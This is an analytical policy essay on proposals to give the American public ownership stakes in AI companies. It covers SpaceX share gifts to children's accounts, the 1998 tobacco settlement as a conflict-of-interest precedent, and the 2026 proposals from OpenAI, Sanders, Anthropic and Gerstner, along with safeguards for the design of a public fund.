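The gift is more durable than Alaska's dividend in one way, because no legislature has to approve it again each year. Once a share is in a child's account, taking it back would mean taking property. Under temporary Treasury rules, families generally can't sell donated shares for five years or until the account's childhood period ends, whichever comes first. This should prevent the quick sales that defeated the purpose of Russia's vouchers. But the children own stock in a single company and have to keep it while the price moves. SpaceX's shares were worth $165 in early July, when its president, Gwynne Shotwell, announced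 a separate gift, according to Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts*. By the day of the November pledge, they had fallen 23%.

A single $255 gift would also provide little income, less than $8 a year at a 3% withdrawal rate. Musk has said he will give every American child another share each year, but he hasn't explained how. He could afford this for a long time, since 70 million shares are about 1% of his holding, but American courts rarely enforce a promise to make a gift. Only his reputation would stop him from ending the gifts after a bad year or a quarrel with a president.

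Capture is harder to judge, because the donor and the government each control part of the process. SpaceX decides how much to give and which accounts qualify, while the Treasury writes the rules of the accounts and did not allow gifts of stock until September 2026. Administration officials had talked to SpaceX about a donation before the launch, while Musk and Trump were repairing their relationship, according to Semafor's *SpaceX, US government discuss stock donation for Trump Accounts* (2026). Donors can also choose their recipients. Shotwell's gift of one share each to more than 2 million children favours lower-income families in Texas, where SpaceX is based. The accounts also bear a sitting president's name, which could turn the other party against them, much as support for Sanders's plan fell among Republicans once pollsters named him.

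The gift leaves Musk in control of SpaceX, with about 82% of the votes. The new shares carry one vote each, while shares of another class, most of which he owns, carry ten. If every account received two shares and all the families voted together, they would have about 0.2% of the votes.

| Holder | Claim on the company's value | Power over the company |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | About 28% | About 77% of votes |
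| Hershey Trust, 2002 | About 31% | About 77% of votes |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% at the restructuring, plus a warrant | Appoints all directors |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of directors |
| American children, if all accounts qualify | About 1% of SpaceX | About 0.2% of votes |

Only the children in the last row would own anything themselves. A foundation could give people a similar individual claim and keep its voting power by voting its shares as a block and crediting their value to individual accounts. It would need directors who do not also sit on the company's board, and a legal duty to pay out a minimum each year, which OpenAI's Foundation does not have.

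## When the recipients depend on the AI companies

A fund can keep AI developers off its board and still end up serving their interests. If millions of people live partly on a company's dividends, anything that hurts the company costs them money, and they will complain to politicians. The developer can therefore gain political influence without bribing anyone. The closest precedent is the 1998 settlement between American states and cigarette makers.

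### The tobacco settlement

In the 1990s, U.S. states sued the largest cigarette companies for the cost of treating sick smokers. Four states settled on their own, and the other 46 signed a joint agreement in November 1998. Governing's *The Drag On Tobacco Bonds* puts the payments at an estimated $246 billion over 25 years. The companies also accepted limits on advertising. In return, the states gave up the right to sue again over those costs (Insurance Journal, 2012).

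The tobacco companies' payments to the states depended on how many cigarettes Americans bought. Heidi Heitkamp, North Dakota's attorney general, told the North Dakota Legislature in 1999 that payments would shrink with every fall in shipments, down to nothing if nobody smoked. They could also shrink if the companies lost customers to manufacturers outside the agreement, unless a state made those manufacturers pay into an escrow account. The states therefore had a financial reason to protect the biggest cigarette makers from cheaper rivals. In 2006, thirty states were defending these escrow laws against three small companies that said the laws violated competition law, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Tobacco Case* (2006).

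Many governments also spent the money early by selling bonds that they would repay from future settlement payments. By April 2003, governments in 17 states had borrowed about $19 billion this way, according to *Philip Morris makes tobacco payment, market still leery*.

That spring, an Illinois judge found that Philip Morris had misled smokers about "light" cigarettes and ordered it to pay $10.1 billion. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond to guarantee payment if the appeal failed. Its chief lawyer warned the states that the bond might make it miss a $2.6 billion settlement payment due in April, KFF Health News' *$12B Bond Could Affect Philip Morris Settlement Payments* reports. Thirty-seven states and territories then asked the judge to lower the bond. Washington's attorney general, Christine Gregoire, who had helped negotiate the settlement, was among the officials who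 took the company's side. The judge halved the bond the day before the payment was due, and Philip Morris paid.

California protected the companies by statute. The law, collected in the state tax agency's *Laws, Regulations and Annotations* (CDTFA, 2024), caps the appeal bond at $150 million in cases against companies in the settlement, however large the verdict. Its stated purpose is "to secure and protect the moneys" due to the state. A bond of $12 billion would be 80 times the cap.

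The states had some respectable reasons. Mike Renner, who ran Ohio's tobacco prevention foundation, argued that a bankrupt Philip Morris might escape the advertising limits. The Illinois Supreme Court threw out the whole verdict in 2005, so the lower bond did not cost smokers money they would otherwise have received. Although the states depended on the payments, 21 of them had raised tobacco taxes the year before the Illinois ruling, so they were defending the company's ability to pay rather than smoking itself. Matthew Myers, who led the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, called the company's warning a "blackmail threat", and it worked even though the payment was worth less than 1% of what the states spent in a year.

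Every cigarette harms the person who smokes it, whereas much of what AI does is useful, so a government that profits from AI's growth is not necessarily profiting from harm. Its conflict of interest would be limited to questions such as whether to delay a dangerous model, let victims sue or help new competitors. But on those questions, a government that owned shares would have a stronger conflict than the tobacco states did. Those states were like creditors, who care mainly that a company stays solvent, while a shareholder loses money from any rule that lowers expected profits. A government could, however, end its dependence by selling its shares.

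### The American proposals of 2026

Five ideas for giving the American public a share in AI companies circulated during the year. They differ most in whether the companies could refuse.

| Proposal | What companies would give | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | 5% of each leading developer, by agreement | A national fund |
| President Trump's "partnership" | Stakes by agreement, size undecided | Undecided |
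| Senator Sanders's bill | 50% of each large AI company, by law | A commission of seven |
| Anthropic's capital accounts | Some shares, amount unspecified | Individuals |
| Brad Gerstner's campaign | Whatever donors choose | Children, in Trump Accounts |

OpenAI proposed its fund in a policy paper in April. Reports in July said Sam Altman had discussed giving the government 5% of OpenAI, worth about $42.6 billion, and wanted every leading American developer to give the same share to a fund modelled on Alaska's (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*). The talks were at a very early stage, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress (Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026).

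Trump told reporters in June that "pieces could be given to the American public". According to Munis's *'Make AI work for ordinary people'* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted a sovereign wealth fund to hold the shares, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts. The administration had published no terms as of July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

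Sanders introduced his bill, S. 4825, on June 18. It would cover companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales and make them issue as many new shares as they already have, so that the public would own half. A company that also has other businesses would have to split them off first. In his summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and pay out 5% of its value a year, or just over $1,000 for each American. Some of the money could go to health care, education and housing instead.

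The fund could not sell its shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), so the payments would have to come from company dividends. Because other shareholders would receive the same dividend per share, companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the public to receive $350 billion. Several of the most valuable companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were not profitable in June. Sanders acknowledged this and said the public would lose nothing, because it would not have paid for the shares. The bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January.

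Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June that taxes on AI companies could fund a basic income and that universal capital accounts were another option. In its economic framework that month, Anthropic (2026) proposed extending the government's new children's accounts to young workers and people in jobs exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. Holders could use the money to retrain or move. Anthropic also asked the government to allow AI company shares in the accounts. The Treasury has since allowed gifts of stock, but adults still have no accounts.

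Gerstner's investment firm, Altimeter Capital, owns shares in OpenAI. He gave $100 million for children in Indiana, and in July he predicted more than $100 billion in private commitments within a year (Bennett, 2026, *Corporate America backs Trump Accounts as investor Brad Gerstner predicts $100B*). Brady (2026, *Billionaires are giving your kid stock. Should you say thank you?*) valued Elon Musk's October promise of one SpaceX share for every child at about $10.7 billion. Even the November pledge of two shares per account would come to about $18 billion if every account qualified.

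### The argument over public stakes

Supporters want the public to own assets before AI makes them expensive. Anthropic argues in its framework that accounts have to start before job losses are visible, because the money needs years to grow. Sanders cares at least as much about shareholder votes as about financial gains. His commission would vote its shares to block company decisions that hurt people, which it couldn't do with a tax or a cash payment. Altman met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should own part of the AI companies, but rejected a 50% stake.

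The main objection is that the same government would own the companies and regulate them. In *An End to AI Competition?*, the American Action Forum, a think tank that favours free markets, expects companies to use a government director to argue for rules that keep new competitors out. It also points out that the commission's representatives would sit on rival companies' boards with identical instructions, and doubts that anyone could enforce the bill's ban on coordinating them. These are predictions, but the tobacco states' escrow laws make the first plausible.

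Others suspect that the offers are meant to buy the administration's goodwill. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the 5% offer looked like a "political move". The offer became public days after Washington delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model, and Axios noted that a stake would give the government a financial interest in whether such releases are limited. But the timing is weak evidence of a bargain. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026), OpenAI had proposed a public fund in April, and the two sides had been discussing a stake for more than a year. A stake would create a conflict of interest whatever Altman's motives were.

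A stake's influence on voters would depend on its size. Suppose a safety rule lowers the value of AI companies by a hypothetical 10%, and the public's fund pays out 5% of its value each year to 340 million people.

| What the public owns | Value | Loss per person | Cut in yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $13 | $0.63 |
| 5% of all companies in Sanders's bill | $700 billion | $206 | $10 |
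| 50% of all companies in Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $2,059 | $103 |

Hardly anyone would oppose a safety rule to save 63 cents, but some people would to save $103, especially if they had lost their jobs and lived on the payments. The largest stake would therefore give the public the most power over developers and the most to lose by using that power. The smallest stake would barely affect voters, but $42.6 billion could still matter to the officials who negotiated it and wanted to show a good return.

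### Money in elections

Developers can also influence the rules by spending on politics. Sanders told reporters that it was hard to negotiate with AI companies because "they have a gun at our heads", meaning that they could pay for campaigns against any candidate who supported regulation.

Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state laws on AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025, mostly to spend on the 2026 elections. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Direct lobbying involves much smaller sums, with OpenAI and Anthropic each reporting about $3 million in federal lobbying spending in 2025. These figures date from before most of the 2026 campaign, so they leave out much of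 that year's spending.

This spending shows that developers have the means to influence a fund's rules, but not that they have done so. The two companies also funded opposing sides, which offers some protection as long as they disagree. Developers would be more likely to agree about a fund that took shares from all of them. The stake that OpenAI discussed was worth about 340 times as much as the $125 million. A gift that large could earn a company more goodwill than any campaign, and voters would probably prefer it.

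### Payments, holdings and votes

Designers of a fund can block some of these routes, though each safeguard leaves others open.

If contributions are gifts, the giver chooses the amount, timing and recipients, and can stop giving. Brady points out that Gwynne Shotwell's gift favours children near SpaceX's central Texas site, where the company has faced lawsuits and protests. Taxpayers also bear part of the cost, because donors can deduct the full market value of the shares without paying tax on the gain. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic owns, not a charity, so Brady expects that its leaders can spend the money as they see fit.

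A law takes those choices away from the company, which can then no longer threaten to stop giving. Developers can still lobby for a weaker law, and the Congressional Research Service expects that companies might challenge Sanders's tax as unconstitutional. The best protection against a threat like Philip Morris's is to collect the shares once, at the start, so that companies have no yearly payment to withhold. Taking the same percentage from every large developer, as both Altman and Sanders propose, would also stop any one company from buying special treatment with a bigger gift.

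A fund that holds only AI shares has a strong interest in AI companies being profitable. Sanders's fund would be the most dependent, because it could never sell. A diversified fund has less at stake in any one company, and it would lose money elsewhere if a developer's gains came at the expense of other businesses it owned. OpenAI's own proposal includes diversified holdings. But an ordinary American index fund is less diversified than it looks, since eight large technology companies with AI businesses make up more than 40% of the S&P 500, according to the Congressional Research Service. Cannon (2026), in *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, proposes giving adults shares in a technology index, which would spread the risk among companies but leave savers dependent on the industry. Buying shares from around the world, along with bonds and property, would reduce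 that dependence.

Voting shares keep a company from ignoring its public owner. Sanders's tax would apply to every class of share in the same proportion, so a founder with 82% of the votes in an AI business, as Musk has in SpaceX, would fall to 41%. The public's half would be enough to block a decision but just short of a majority. In practice, commissioners would control those votes. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and a developer with friends in both places could influence the list. Non-voting shares give politicians no such power to abuse, but they leave the company free to keep its profits and never pay a dividend. As a compromise, the fund could vote only on matters that affect its claim, such as dividends, a sale of the company or the creation of new kinds of shares. That would protect the money and leave the safety of AI models to regulators.

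### Custody, ownership and oversight

A custodian in another country makes it harder for the developer's home government to empty the fund or take over its management. This matters most for a fund that pays people worldwide. A foreign custodian offers little protection against the developer itself, which might find a small country easier to influence than a large one. The home government would also keep its authority over the company. It could tax the dividends, forbid the company to send them abroad or order it to cancel the shares.

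The United States used such power after the Taliban took over Afghanistan in 2021, when it froze about $7 billion that the Afghan central bank kept in New York. In 2022 it moved half of the money to a new foundation in Geneva, which had an American official on its board and was not independent of Washington. A fund that holds AI shares would benefit most from a foreign custodian if it sold some of the shares early and held the proceeds in several countries.

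If each person legally owns their shares, no minister can spend the fund, and no developer can gain all the votes by winning over one manager. But scattered owners are unlikely to vote together, and direct ownership can make people more dependent on the company. A parent who sees a SpaceX share in a child's account has a more obvious interest in the price than someone who owns a tiny part of a national fund. Brady adds that families cannot refuse particular stocks, and the five-year holding rule keeps them from selling in a crisis. People could keep individual ownership without this dependence if an independent manager exchanged the donated shares for a broad mix of investments and credited each account.

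If the regulator is separate from the fund, no single office has to weigh a safety rule against its own returns. In 2003 many of the attorneys general who had sued the tobacco companies were also responsible for collecting the settlement, and they asked for the lower bond. Sanders's bill would combine the roles again by requiring commissioners to promote public safety and financial solvency while paying a popular dividend out of profits that safety measures might reduce. Separation has limits, because the same president could appoint the leaders of both bodies and the same legislature would set their budgets. The regulator would need fixed terms for its leaders, its own source of money and a rule that its staff may not own AI shares. That rule is harder to apply when the government has put such shares into accounts for the staff's children.

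Independent audits guard against theft, secret side payments and sales to insiders at low prices, but they are less useful against influence that breaks no rule. An auditor would find nothing wrong with a fund that kept perfect accounts and always voted as the developer's managers wished. The fund would also have to publish its votes, its reasons and its meetings with developers, so that outsiders could see a pattern. It also matters who appoints the auditor. Malaysia's 1MDB, for example, replaced two audit firms that questioned its books. Even full disclosure would not have stopped the states from supporting Philip Morris in the Illinois case. They did so openly, in a court filing, because they needed the money.
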